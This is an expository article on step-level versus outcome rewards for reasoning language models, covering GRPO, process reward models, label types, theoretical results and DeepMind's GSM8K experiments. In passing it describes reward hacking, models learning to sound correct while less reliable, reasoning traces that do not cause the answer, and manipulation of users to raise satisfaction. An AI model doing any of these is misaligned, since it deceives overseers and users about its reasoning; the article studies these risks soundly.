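# Step-level rewards and the verifiability of model reasoning

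## What step-level rewards are and what it means to check a reasoning trace

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. A developer can train such a model by rewarding only the final answer, or can use step-level rewards, which reward each step of the reasoning. People who favour step-level rewards say that they improve the model's answers and also make its reasoning traceable, meaning that a reader can find where the reasoning went wrong and correct it. A training method could, however, make a model right more often without making its reasoning easier to check, or the reverse.

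### Traces, steps and a small problem

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. The text the model writes on the way to its answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A step is one unit of the trace, and where one step ends and the next begins is a matter of convention. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) treats each new line as a step. *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) allows a step to be anything from a single token to a whole segment of text, but notes that most systems use something like a self-contained thought.

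Take a problem small enough to check by eye. A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells 6 pens. How many are left? The answer is 90. Here are three invented traces:

- Trace A: 12 × 8 = 98. Then 98 − 6 = 90.
- Trace B: 12 × 8 = 96. Then 96 − 6 = 80.
- Trace C: 12 × 8 = 96. Then 96 − 6 = 90. But when an experimenter changes the 96 to another number and lets the model carry on, it still answers 90.

Trace A makes two errors that cancel out. That may look contrived, but real models do produce such things. Uesato and colleagues print a case in which a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. Their model, which they had trained on final answers only, worked out 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and arrived at 12. The answer is correct. (They picked the example for its badness,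 and admit as much.)

### How a reward reaches the text

In reinforcement learning on reasoning traces, the model writes several responses to a question, and a scoring procedure gives them numbers called rewards. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring text more probable and low-scoring text less probable.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, such as 1 for an answer of 90 and 0 for anything else. A process reward, or step-level reward, applies to individual steps. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining the two, describes the usual trade-off. When a program can reliably check the answer, an outcome reward is dependable and hard to cheat, but it comes only once per response and doesn't directly show which steps helped. Process rewards give more frequent feedback on particular steps, but they usually come from a learned model that can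 be biased or badly calibrated. That model is also open to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what its designers wanted to encourage.

A widely used algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well a response is going. GRPO does without that network. For each question the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm compares each response's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

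group-relative advantage of response i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Every token in the response receives the same number. The update raises the tokens' probabilities if the number is positive and lowers them if it is negative. To keep an update from going too far, the algorithm gives no extra credit for moving a token's probability beyond a narrow range, and it adds a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, explains the number as the value of a response relative to other responses to the same prompt.

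Suppose the three pen traces form one group, which is small compared with the 64 responses per question that DeepSeek sampled. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a form of GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, which would give the traces 1, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives traces A and C +0.71 each and trace B −1.41. So training makes "12 × 8 = 98" more probable, because it appeared in a response that ended on 90, and makes "12 × 8 = 96" less probable where it appeared in trace B. If all three traces had ended on 90, their normalized rewards would all have been zero and the comparison would have given no training signal.

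*DeepSeekMath* also gives a version for process rewards. A scoring model rates every step of every response, the algorithm normalises those ratings over the whole group, and each token receives the sum of the normalised ratings for its own step and all later steps. Take an ideal scorer that gives 1 to a correct step and 0 to a wrong one. The six steps then score 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each wrong step becomes −1 and each correct step +1. Adding them up gives this:

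| Trace | Outcome reward, all tokens | Process reward, line 1 | Process reward, line 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (98, then 90) | +0.71 | −2 | −1 |
| B (96, then 80) | −1.41 | 0 | −1 |
| C (96, then 90) | +0.71 | +2 | +1 |

The process reward separates trace A from trace C, which the outcome reward cannot do. But it is still coarse, since the correct first line of trace B receives no reward because of the mistake in the next line. Trace C scores highest under the process reward and ties for the highest score under the outcome reward, even though the model's answer does not depend on the written steps. The text does not show this, so a scorer that reads only the text cannot penalise it.

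In a stricter sense, the advantage of a step is how much adding it changes the probability of a given final result. If a model reaches the answer 90 in 70% of its attempts from the question alone, and in 95% after writing 12 × 8 = 96, that step has an advantage of 25 percentage points. The outcome version of GRPO compares finished responses and applies the result evenly across the text of each one, so it doesn't measure how individual steps change that probability.

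### Outcome and process reward models

A program can check a final answer, such as 90, against an answer key. No simple program can judge an arbitrary sentence in a free-form argument, so developers train models to score it. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a trace ends in the right answer, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step.

An ORM can produce a number after every step, just as a PRM can, but the two learn from different labels. In the set-up of Uesato and colleagues, the ORM's label for a step records whether the full response reached the reference answer. The PRM's label records whether the steps so far are correct, according to human annotators who marked the first major mistake. For the line 12 × 8 = 98 in trace A, the ORM's label is "correct", because the response ended on 90, and the PRM's label is "incorrect". For the line 12 × 8 = 96 in trace B, the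 labels are reversed. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines an ORM as a trivial PRM that treats the whole response as a single step.

A developer can use a reward model during training, or can leave the answering model unchanged and use the reward model to pick the best of many finished responses. Picking requires one score per solution. In the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) calculated this score by multiplying the step scores together. If the PRM gives the two lines of trace B probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10, the solution scores 0.095. The researchers also paid people to label about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral and released the result as a dataset, PRM800K.

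Step labels can measure different things. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that PRM800K contains human judgements, while Math-Shepherd, another dataset, relies on rollouts. The model continues from a given step many times, and the label reflects how often it reaches the right answer. Human annotators judge whether a step is correct, but a rollout label estimates how promising the step is, so a false step can score well if the model usually recovers from it.

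A process reward also doesn't have to come from a PRM. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), a program checks intermediate claims about chess positions and mathematics by fixed rules. *FaithMed* (2026), a training method for medical reasoning, evaluates each step against the rubric items that apply to it. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes the kind of feedback in the data from the kind of reward model built from it, because a PRM can learn without step-by-step data. Process and outcome rewards are now often used together, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes process-level feedback as a supplement to sparse outcome checks.

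### What "verifiable" can mean

The terms "verifiable" and "verifier" can be misleading here. In "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", "verifiable" means that a program can check the final answer, even if the trace is gibberish. Researchers also often call reward models "verifier models", as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes, whether those models evaluate answers or steps. Neither usage implies that a person can follow the reasoning. For the traceability claim, verifiability covers the properties that let a checker establish from the trace whether an answer is right, and why.

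Answer accuracy stands outside that list. It is the share of questions whose final answer is right, and one can measure it without reading a word of the working. (Even this is less clean than it sounds: according to the *Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, rule-based checkers sometimes reject answers that are equivalent to the right one.)

Step correctness means that each line of a solution is true and follows from the lines before it. The line 98 − 6 = 90 is incorrect, and so is "there are 2 days in a day", although the multiplication beside it is correct. Uesato and colleagues measured this with trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one incorrect step. They excluded solutions with a wrong final answer because an answer key already catches those, and they were concerned with the mistakes it misses.

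A step is faithful to its context if the documents or data given to the model support it. This is different from being true. A medical trace may state a correct fact about a drug that appears in none of the studies the model retrieved, or may faithfully report a study that is mistaken. *FaithMed* argues for step-level rewards on the basis of faithfulness, because a reward for the final answer gives little guidance on whether the intermediate decisions respected the evidence. A trace drifts when steps depart from the premises, the sources or the prescribed method, and later steps carry the departure forward. A pen trace that mistakenly began with 12 boxes of 9 pens would go on to 108 and then 102 with no arithmetic errors.

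A trace is causally faithful if the answer depends on the stated steps, so that changing a step changes the answer accordingly. Reading the trace can't establish this. Someone has to change a step, for instance by replacing 96 with 86, and see whether the model now answers 80. In trace C it does not. Uesato and colleagues warned early on that a written trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning, since most of the computation happens in the network's activations. There is reason to doubt that trace A is faithful even before any test. A model working from its own first line would have got 92. It may have reached 90 by some other route and written the subtraction to fit, or it may just have made two mistakes, and the text doesn't show which.

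Legibility is how easily and reliably a reader can check a trace. It depends on both the reader and the text. Almost anyone can check two lines of arithmetic, while forty pages of algebra can be correct and still be legible to few readers.

Finally, traceability is whether a reader can use the trace to find the step where the reasoning went wrong and what depended on that step. Research on error location usually narrows this to finding the earliest wrong step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports that this task remains difficult even for strong PRMs on two benchmarks. Someone repairing a long argument also has to know which later conclusions still hold without the wrong step.

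The pen traces compare as follows:

| Property | A (98, then 90) | B (96, then 80) | C (96, then 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Step correctness | Both lines wrong | Line 1 right, line 2 wrong | Both lines right |
| Context faithfulness | Takes its numbers from the problem | Takes its numbers from the problem | Takes its numbers from the problem |
| Causal faithfulness | Doubtful, since 98 − 6 is 92; needs a test | Unknown without a test | Absent: the answer stays at 90 after an edit |
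| Legibility | High | High | High |
| Traceability | Errors easy to find, but the right answer gives no reason to look | Error in line 2, with nothing after it to repair | No error to find; had the answer been wrong, the text might not show the cause |

Trace B is the worst of the three on answer accuracy, but it is the most useful to a reader who wants to find and fix a mistake, and a teacher would probably rather mark it than trace A. Only an experiment would show that trace C's written steps did not produce its answer. If the model behind trace C later gave a wrong answer, a reader could correct the written steps without changing whatever produced the answer.

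### Where the traceability claim comes from

The idea of supervising steps in order to understand a system is older than PRMs for language models, and it began as a proposal about how to build machine learning systems. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, placed these systems on a spectrum. At one end are outcome-based systems, which developers optimise end to end against final results. At the other are process-based systems, which developers build from "human-understandable task decompositions" and supervise step by step. One of their comparisons was to the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no earlier launches of the telescope to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

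Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two main reasons for supervising process over outcomes. It can work on tasks where nobody can observe the outcome in time, such as forecasts over decades, and it leaves no outcome measure for the system to game. They also linked it to traceability, since builders can better tell what each component is doing when a system has less uninterpretable intermediate state. They credited Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato with most of the ideas. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a later post on the same forum, records that Holden Karnofsky, who took up the proposal, also named Christiano as his main source.

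Their proposal was about systems with separate parts. One model might turn a question into search queries, another might extract passages from the results, and a third might summarise them. The third model receives only the passages, so its summary depends on them, and the system's design guarantees causal faithfulness between the parts. A single network that writes a trace and then an answer offers no such guarantee, no matter how many of its steps were rewarded. Uesato and colleagues warn about written traces but make this same exception for "strictly modular approaches". The argument for traceability lost this guarantee, its strongest support, when people applied it to single models.

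The best-known version of the claim is in OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which said that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce a chain of thought "endorsed by humans" and was more likely to yield interpretable reasoning. In the accompanying paper, Lightman and colleagues make the narrower claim that process supervision specifies the exact location of any errors. This is true of the labels, since an annotator who marks line 2 of trace B has said where the mistake is, but it doesn't show whether a reader can locate errors in new traces. The paper also used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, and did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote them. The experiment therefore did not show what happens to a model's own reasoning when it is trained with step-level rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that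 it was unknown how far the results would apply beyond mathematics.

Later surveys repeated the claim with fewer reservations. Besta and colleagues write that step labels help a model to generate "accurate and interpretable solutions". Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, say that PRMs are interpretable because they locate errors precisely. They cite PRM800K in support, but PRM800K is a collection of labels and does not test readers. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) refers to controllability. *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (2026) includes "transparency and error correction" in its definition of process supervision in the narrow sense. That makes the claim almost impossible to falsify, which is a good reason not to adopt the definition.

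### The competing views

Researchers disagree about what step-level rewards achieve, and they hold at least five different positions. In 2023, OpenAI hoped these rewards would improve accuracy and verifiability together.

A more modest view is that step-level rewards mainly improve the reasoning steps. Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on steps and feedback on final answers led to similar rates of wrong final answers but clearly different rates of trace error. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* reports that training on outcomes alone can raise task performance while the reasoning gets worse.

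Others think outcome rewards are enough. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* questions the need for step-level feedback on theoretical grounds. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) gives a practical reason for doubt. It describes many attempts to split steps in different ways and score them with language models, rules and measures of uncertainty. None gave a useful training signal at any of three model sizes on two datasets. The rewards that looked plausible for linear algebra also differed substantially from those for logical inference.

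A fourth position is that a readable trace does not explain the model's answer, whichever reward the model was trained with. The *Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* calls a visible trace "suggestive evidence, not proof of mechanism". People who hold this view can accept every reported gain in step correctness and still deny that anyone has learned why the model answered as it did.

The last position, that rewarding the text may make it less informative, is the least comfortable for supporters of step-level rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a PRM favours steps that look plausible over steps that are valid, a model may learn "to sound correct while becoming less reliable".

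## What theory says a step-level reward can and cannot guarantee

Step-level rewards measure different things, and each can encourage only what it measures. Theorists treat the language model as a policy, written π, that assigns a probability to each possible next step, and ask which policy would earn the highest average reward.

### The two objectives

Let x be a question and y a response with H steps. Training on an outcome reward looks for the policy with the highest expected reward on the final answer:

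J_out(π) = E[ R(x, y) ], where R is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise

E stands for the average over questions and over the responses that π writes, so J_out is simply answer accuracy on the training questions. For a process reward, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds up the scores of the steps, and the objective becomes:

J_proc(π) = E[ r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H ], where r_t is the score of step t, given the question and the steps so far

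The final answer has no place in the second formula unless one of the step scores depends on it. If each right line scores 1 and each wrong line 0, pen traces A, B and C earn totals of 0, 1 and 2, while their outcome rewards are 1, 0 and 1. Trace B has the wrong answer and still beats trace A. (A sum also grows with the number of steps, which can encourage padding.)

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a condition for the process and outcome objectives to agree. At each point in a response, every next step that leads to the best achievable process total must also lead to the best achievable outcome. The scores of single steps aren't enough to check this condition, because a low-scoring step may lead to high-scoring ones.

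### Correctness labels and value labels

The human judgements in PRM800K are correctness labels, which record whether a step is right. Rollout labels are value labels, which record how often continuations from the step reach the right answer.

Value labels became popular because they are cheap. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided paying annotators by defining a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A second model, the completer, finishes the solution N times from the step, and a program checks the answers. If M of them are right, the soft label is M/N. The hard label is 1 if at least one is right and 0 otherwise. They labelled the steps of roughly 440,000 solutions this way, with eight continuations per step, and trained their PRM on the hard labels.

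They also checked the method against a small and easy sample, 160 steps of primary-school arithmetic that they had labelled by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. More continuations made the hard labels worse, apparently because of false positives. For example, if the completer succeeds from a bad step 10% of the time, the step has a 34% chance of a hard label of 1 with four continuations and a 57% chance with eight. The soft labels, however, moved closer to the human ones with more continuations.

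The agreement also depends on the completer, since a weak one may fail after a correct step and a strong one may succeed after an incorrect step. *SCAN* (2025) describes a PRM trained on such labels as an estimate of the completer's potential, which "differs significantly" from the correctness of the step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) would reserve the name PRM for models that judge correctness and call the others value models. But according to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the literature still sometimes defines PRMs as estimators of future success, so interpreting a PRM's scores requires knowing which kind of label it learned from.

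### A false step that scores well

Reinforcement learning has standard definitions for these quantities. Let s be the question together with the steps so far, and a the next step.

V(s) = the probability that π reaches the right answer when it continues from s

Q(s, a) = the same probability after π has added step a

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V and Q are both values, and A is the advantage. In the earlier example, a correct line raised the chance of success from 70% to 95%, so V was 0.70, Q was 0.95 and A was 0.25.

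Now suppose a weak model solves the pen problem in half of its attempts, so V is 0.50 before the first step. Consider two possible first steps. One contains a false product but prompts a check, and the model usually repairs the mistake. The other is a true restatement of the problem. With invented but possible numbers:

| Next step | Correctness label | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
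| "12 × 8 = 98. Check by splitting 12 into 10 and 2." | 0 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| "There are 12 boxes with 8 pens in each." | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The false step has the higher value and the higher advantage. Both numbers are correct, because the step makes this model more likely to give 90 as its final answer, but they don't measure whether the step is true. A reader who used the scores to find errors would miss the false step.

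In practice, the probabilities of 0.55 and 0.50 can't be observed directly. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that the share of successful continuations is a noisy estimate of a hidden probability and could change if the step were sampled again. With eight continuations per step, the false step would score higher in roughly half of all trials, the true step would score higher in a third, and the rest would be ties. Each step would need about 800 continuations for the gap of 0.05 to reach twice its standard error. Hard labels would hide the difference, because both steps would almost certainly get a 1.

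A low value is also ambiguous. It may follow a mistake or a correct step into an argument that the model can't finish. Values also carry over from one step to the next. Once an error has cut the chance of success to 0.10, the good steps after it may also score 0.10 each, so someone looking for the error should look for the drop rather than the low scores. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives a related example from search, in which ranking steps by value places one that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 above one that raises it by 0.20, only because the first started from a better position.

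Setlur and colleagues therefore reward advantages, which they call progress. They deliberately avoid rewarding correctness, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer. They measure progress with a separate model, the prover, because the trained model's own advantages would lead to exactly the same update as the outcome reward alone. A very strong prover is not much use either, since it can succeed from almost anywhere and hardly any step changes its chance of success. A prover weaker than the trained model can be better, provided that it distinguishes that model's good steps from its bad ones. This may well be a good way to raise accuracy, but the step scores are not meant to record which steps are true.

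*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* labels only the position of the first wrong step, because what counts as correct can become ambiguous after that. This kind of correctness label doesn't show which later lines depend on the mistake, such as the 108 calculated from 9 pens per box.

### How much data each kind of feedback needs

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, is the best-known theoretical case against collecting step labels. It considers a learner with a fixed set of responses from an earlier policy. The learner receives the true reward of every step under process supervision, but only the total for each response under outcome supervision.

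A learner with totals can try to reconstruct the step rewards. It searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step scores add up most closely to the observed totals, by least squares. It then treats the fitted scores as real and passes them to any algorithm that expects step rewards. The main theorem bounds the resulting error in the estimated performance of any policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ:

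| estimated J(π) − true J(π) | ≲ H^(3/2) × √( C × log(K/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of responses, K is the number of candidate reward functions, and ≲ leaves out constant factors. For each situation and step, we compute the ratio of how often π reaches that situation and chooses that step to how often the earlier policy did. C, which measures coverage, is the largest of these ratios.

The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the responses are independent samples from one policy, and that C is not too large. The last assumption matters most. A cruder analysis would use the ratio between the probabilities of whole responses, which can be exponentially larger. If π is twice as likely as the earlier policy to make each of ten choices, and the situation at each step doesn't depend on the earlier choices, the ratio is 2 for a single step and 1,024 for the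 whole response.

Totals are enough, even though a score that is too high on one step could cancel a score that is too low on another. The proof relies on many responses passing through the same situation. What follows that situation doesn't depend on how the response got there, so the errors before it can't consistently cancel the different errors that come after. Outcome supervision therefore needs no more data than process supervision, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

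This result is weaker for language models than it first looks. When a model writes text, the situation at each step is everything it has written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. The coverage ratio then essentially becomes the ratio for whole responses, as the paper acknowledges for models that work token by token. The comparison still holds formally, because the worst-case bounds for process supervision contain the same ratio, but either kind of learner may need an enormous amount of data. The guarantee also requires data collected in advance, whereas GRPO trains on responses that the model writes as it learns. For such learning, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves an exponential gap in favour of step-by-step feedback. However, it also gives a simpler and more efficient method for deterministic settings such as writing text, where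 adding a given step to a given text has only one result. The exponential gap therefore does not necessarily carry over to reasoning traces.

For traceability, it matters more that the theorem compares two ways of observing the same reward. If that reward is 1 for each correct step, the total for trace A is 0, while a check of the final answer gives 1. An answer check gives the total only for a reward that stays at zero until the last step. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that checking answers will teach sound steps. In practice, Lightman and colleagues found that whole-solution labels from a large PRM were noticeably more effective than labels from an answer check, which accepts flawed solutions with the right answer.

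The theorem also doesn't guarantee that each reconstructed step score is correct. If we move half a point from the line 12 × 8 = 96 to whichever line follows it, trace B scores 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 0, and trace C scores 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 1 and 1. Both totals stay the same, so the shift can't be detected from totals, however many we collect. A policy trained on these scores would do just as well, but a reader could no longer tell from them which line of trace B is wrong. This is consistent with the criticism in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that step scores learned from whole-response labels often fail to locate errors reliably.

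### Step rewards that add up to an outcome reward

The second result in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* is that the advantages of any policy μ, good or bad, can serve as an optimal process reward. A learner can estimate the advantage of each step under μ if it can check final answers and sample continuations.

For text, this takes one line to derive. The value after one step is the value before the next, so when the advantages in a response are added together, all the values in the middle cancel:

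A_1 + A_2 + … + A_H = R(x, y) − V(x)

The sum of the step advantages is the outcome reward minus the chance of success given only the question, and that chance doesn't depend on what the model writes. The policy with the highest total advantage is therefore the one with the highest answer accuracy. Estimated advantages work nearly as well, with a loss that grows with the estimation error and the number of steps.

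Raw values don't have this property. The paper proves this with a small example, given here with descriptive names. A solver chooses between algebra and estimation, then finishes carefully or carelessly. Algebra earns 1 if careful and 0 if careless, while estimation earns 2/3 if careful and 1/2 if careless. The scores come from a policy μ that chooses algebra and is always careless.

| Route, finished carefully | True reward | Sum of values under μ | Sum of advantages under μ |
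|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Estimation | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A solver trained on values would choose estimation and lose a third of the available reward, because the value at the second step includes expected reward already counted at the first. The advantages recover the true rewards exactly.

"Optimal" here means optimal for the expected reward. In the pen traces, where the chance of success from the question is 0.70, the formula gives traces A and C a total advantage of 0.30 each and trace B −0.70. A and C get the same total even though both lines of A are false and both lines of C are true. A reward like this can speed up learning, but it only divides the outcome reward among the steps.

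*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) makes a much stronger claim for PRMs. It claims to prove that they exclude shortcut reasoning by limiting the information available at each step. This can't be true of everything called a PRM, since a PRM that scores advantages gives trace A, whose errors cancel, the same total as sound working. Any such proof has to assume a scorer that penalises shortcuts, and the main difficulty is building one.

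### From the text to the computation

Even with a perfect scorer, which gave 1 to every true and relevant step and 0 to everything else, training could at best produce a model whose written steps are always right. The model's answers might still not depend on those steps.

The reward depends only on the question and the text. Two models that write the same responses with the same probabilities therefore get the same expected reward from any scorer, even if their internal computations differ. One might use the 96 it has just written, while the other, like the model behind trace C, might not. Only altering that product would reveal the difference, and training never includes that case if the model never writes a false product. The reward constrains the computation only as far as producing the text requires. Training might still favour the model that uses its own steps, perhaps because that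 is easier to learn, but the objective doesn't require it.

Some problems, however, are too long for a model to solve without writing out intermediate steps, so its answer to them has to depend on the text. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. To carry out a longer chain of dependent operations than those layers allow, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

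*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written word. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, the upper bounds range from 4,490 operations in the smallest model to 11,662 in the largest. These are elementary operations such as single additions, so they don't translate into steps of human reasoning, though a calculation as short as 12 × 8 − 6 surely fits within the available depth. If a model fed its internal vectors back to itself instead of words, and nobody could interpret them, the depth would also grow in proportion to the number of times it did so.

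*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the reply that holds however the model was trained. The ceiling is the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on a task. If an experimenter replaces the trace with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. The paper tests this on a task that amounts to working out the combined effect of a long sequence of rotations. There are 60 possible results, so guessing succeeds 1.7% of the time. Small transformers that wrote down each running result were right every time on sequences of up to 128 rotations. When the trace was replaced, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%.

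Models that then went through reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer alone depended on their traces just as completely. They scored 71% to 80% with the trace and under 2% without it. The reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that traces are decoration, but it gives little support to step-level rewards in particular, because the dependence comes from the task and the architecture and also arises with an outcome reward.

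The reply is also weaker for shorter problems. In the same experiments, models without a trace failed at 16 rotations if they had two layers and at 64 if they had four, but a model with eight layers still got 89% right at 64. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) says that a related bound applies only at astronomically large input lengths, and treats it as motivation for experiments, not as a prediction. Ordinary mathematics problems fall between these extremes. He and colleagues found that four open models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark when their traces were replaced by filler, so the answers to those problems need not depend on the text of the trace.

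Even when a model needs its text, a reader may not be able to follow it. He et al. note that their theorems don't require the trace to be faithful or readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) discusses a definition under which a model that reasons in short made-up symbols would count as no more opaque than one that reasons in English. Brown-Cohen et al. caution that a written token is a snapshot of part of the computation and can fall far short of explaining the method.

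A PRM that grades a trace in one pass also has fixed computational depth, so He and colleagues conclude that it can check a step only if the step follows by a short computation from the question and a few earlier steps. Each running product in the rotation task qualifies because it follows from the previous product and one new rotation. If a trace skips a long calculation, a one-pass PRM would have to redo that calculation to grade the step, and if the trace gives only a conclusion, the PRM would have to solve the whole problem.

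## Training experiments in mathematics

Most experiments that compare answer rewards with step rewards use mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers and people can usually agree on whether a step is right. Mathematics is also an easy case for answer rewards. Uesato and colleagues point out that a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding right answers already discourages many wrong steps. They expect the two kinds of feedback to diverge more in other fields, where a bad step may help to get a good result. For instance, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

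### The first controlled comparison

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made their comparison using a 70-billion-parameter language model. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems with whole-number answers, and 1,319 of them were used for testing.

The researchers started their models in one of two ways. The few-shot start put five solved examples in the prompt and changed nothing else. The imitation start trained the model to reproduce the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. They count imitation as process supervision because the model learns from every human step, though imitation involves no rewards.

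Some models then went through expert iteration, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. With answer rewards, the model writes 96 solutions to each problem and learns to imitate those that reached the right answer. With ORM rewards, it imitates the solution the ORM scores highest. With PRM rewards, the model writes 96 candidates for the next line, continues from the one with the highest PRM score, and repeats this until it reaches an answer.

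The annotators who labelled steps for the PRM had a reference solution to compare with. They counted a step as a major mistake if it was incorrect or had to be undone to reach the right solution. They produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one. Two raters then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of ten models. The low end of each range below includes only errors that both raters marked, and the high end includes errors that at least one marked.

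| Start | Further training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Answer rewards | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Imitation | Answer rewards | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Few-shot | Answer rewards | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
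| Imitation | Answer rewards | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Few-shot | ORM rewards | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation | ORM rewards | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation | PRM rewards | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Training on answers alone and imitating human solutions led to nearly the same share of wrong answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. The answer labels were much shorter, at one to four tokens per question compared with hundreds for a written solution. But among solutions that reached the right answer, 19.8% contained mistakes when the model had learned from answers alone, compared with 11.4% when it had imitated people. An outcome reward model (ORM) lowered the 19.8% to 12.4%, which is more than three times the 3.8% for the model trained with rewards from a process reward model (PRM).

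The two models in this last comparison, which people often cite in favour of step-level rewards, differ in more than their rewards. The 3.8% model had also learned from human solutions, and a PRM selected its output. Among the models that began with imitation and had a reward model to select their output, trace error was indistinguishable: 3.7% after answer rewards, 3.4% after ORM rewards and 3.8% after PRM rewards. (The paper's summary gives 12.4% as the best trace error of any model trained directly on final answers, but its own table includes one at 3.7%.) The experiment did not include PRM training from the few-shot start, where there would have been the most errors to fix. It therefore gives good evidence that a model needs some information about steps, from human solutions or from a reward model, but little evidence that it needs step labels in particular.

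The ranges are also very wide. If an error counts only when both raters saw it, the rates of 12.4% and 3.8% correspond to about four flawed solutions in 200 and one in 200. If one rater is enough, they correspond to about 46 and 14. The order is the same either way, but the size of the gap depends on how strict the raters are. They agreed on 87% of the solutions, but most solutions were fine, and two people who rarely mark errors will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Kappa was 0.915 when annotators looked for the first mistake in the training solutions, which included many with wrong answers.

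Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes with one clear mistake, while the errors behind a right answer can be subtle. In one example, a boat takes on 0.2 litres of water per foot, and the model writes "per second" but still multiplies by the distance. Another solution counted as an error because it had a blank line before the answer, though the researchers thought the solution was correct. The low kappa is also a problem for traceability because it suggests that people with a problem and its solution in front of them may still disagree about whether primary-school working contains a mistake.

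### Why an ORM can learn to judge steps

The few-shot model with ORM rewards had a trace error of 5.5%, although its ORM was trained only on whether final answers were correct. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORMs' predictions, averaged over all steps, matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the answer labels used in training only 77% of the time.

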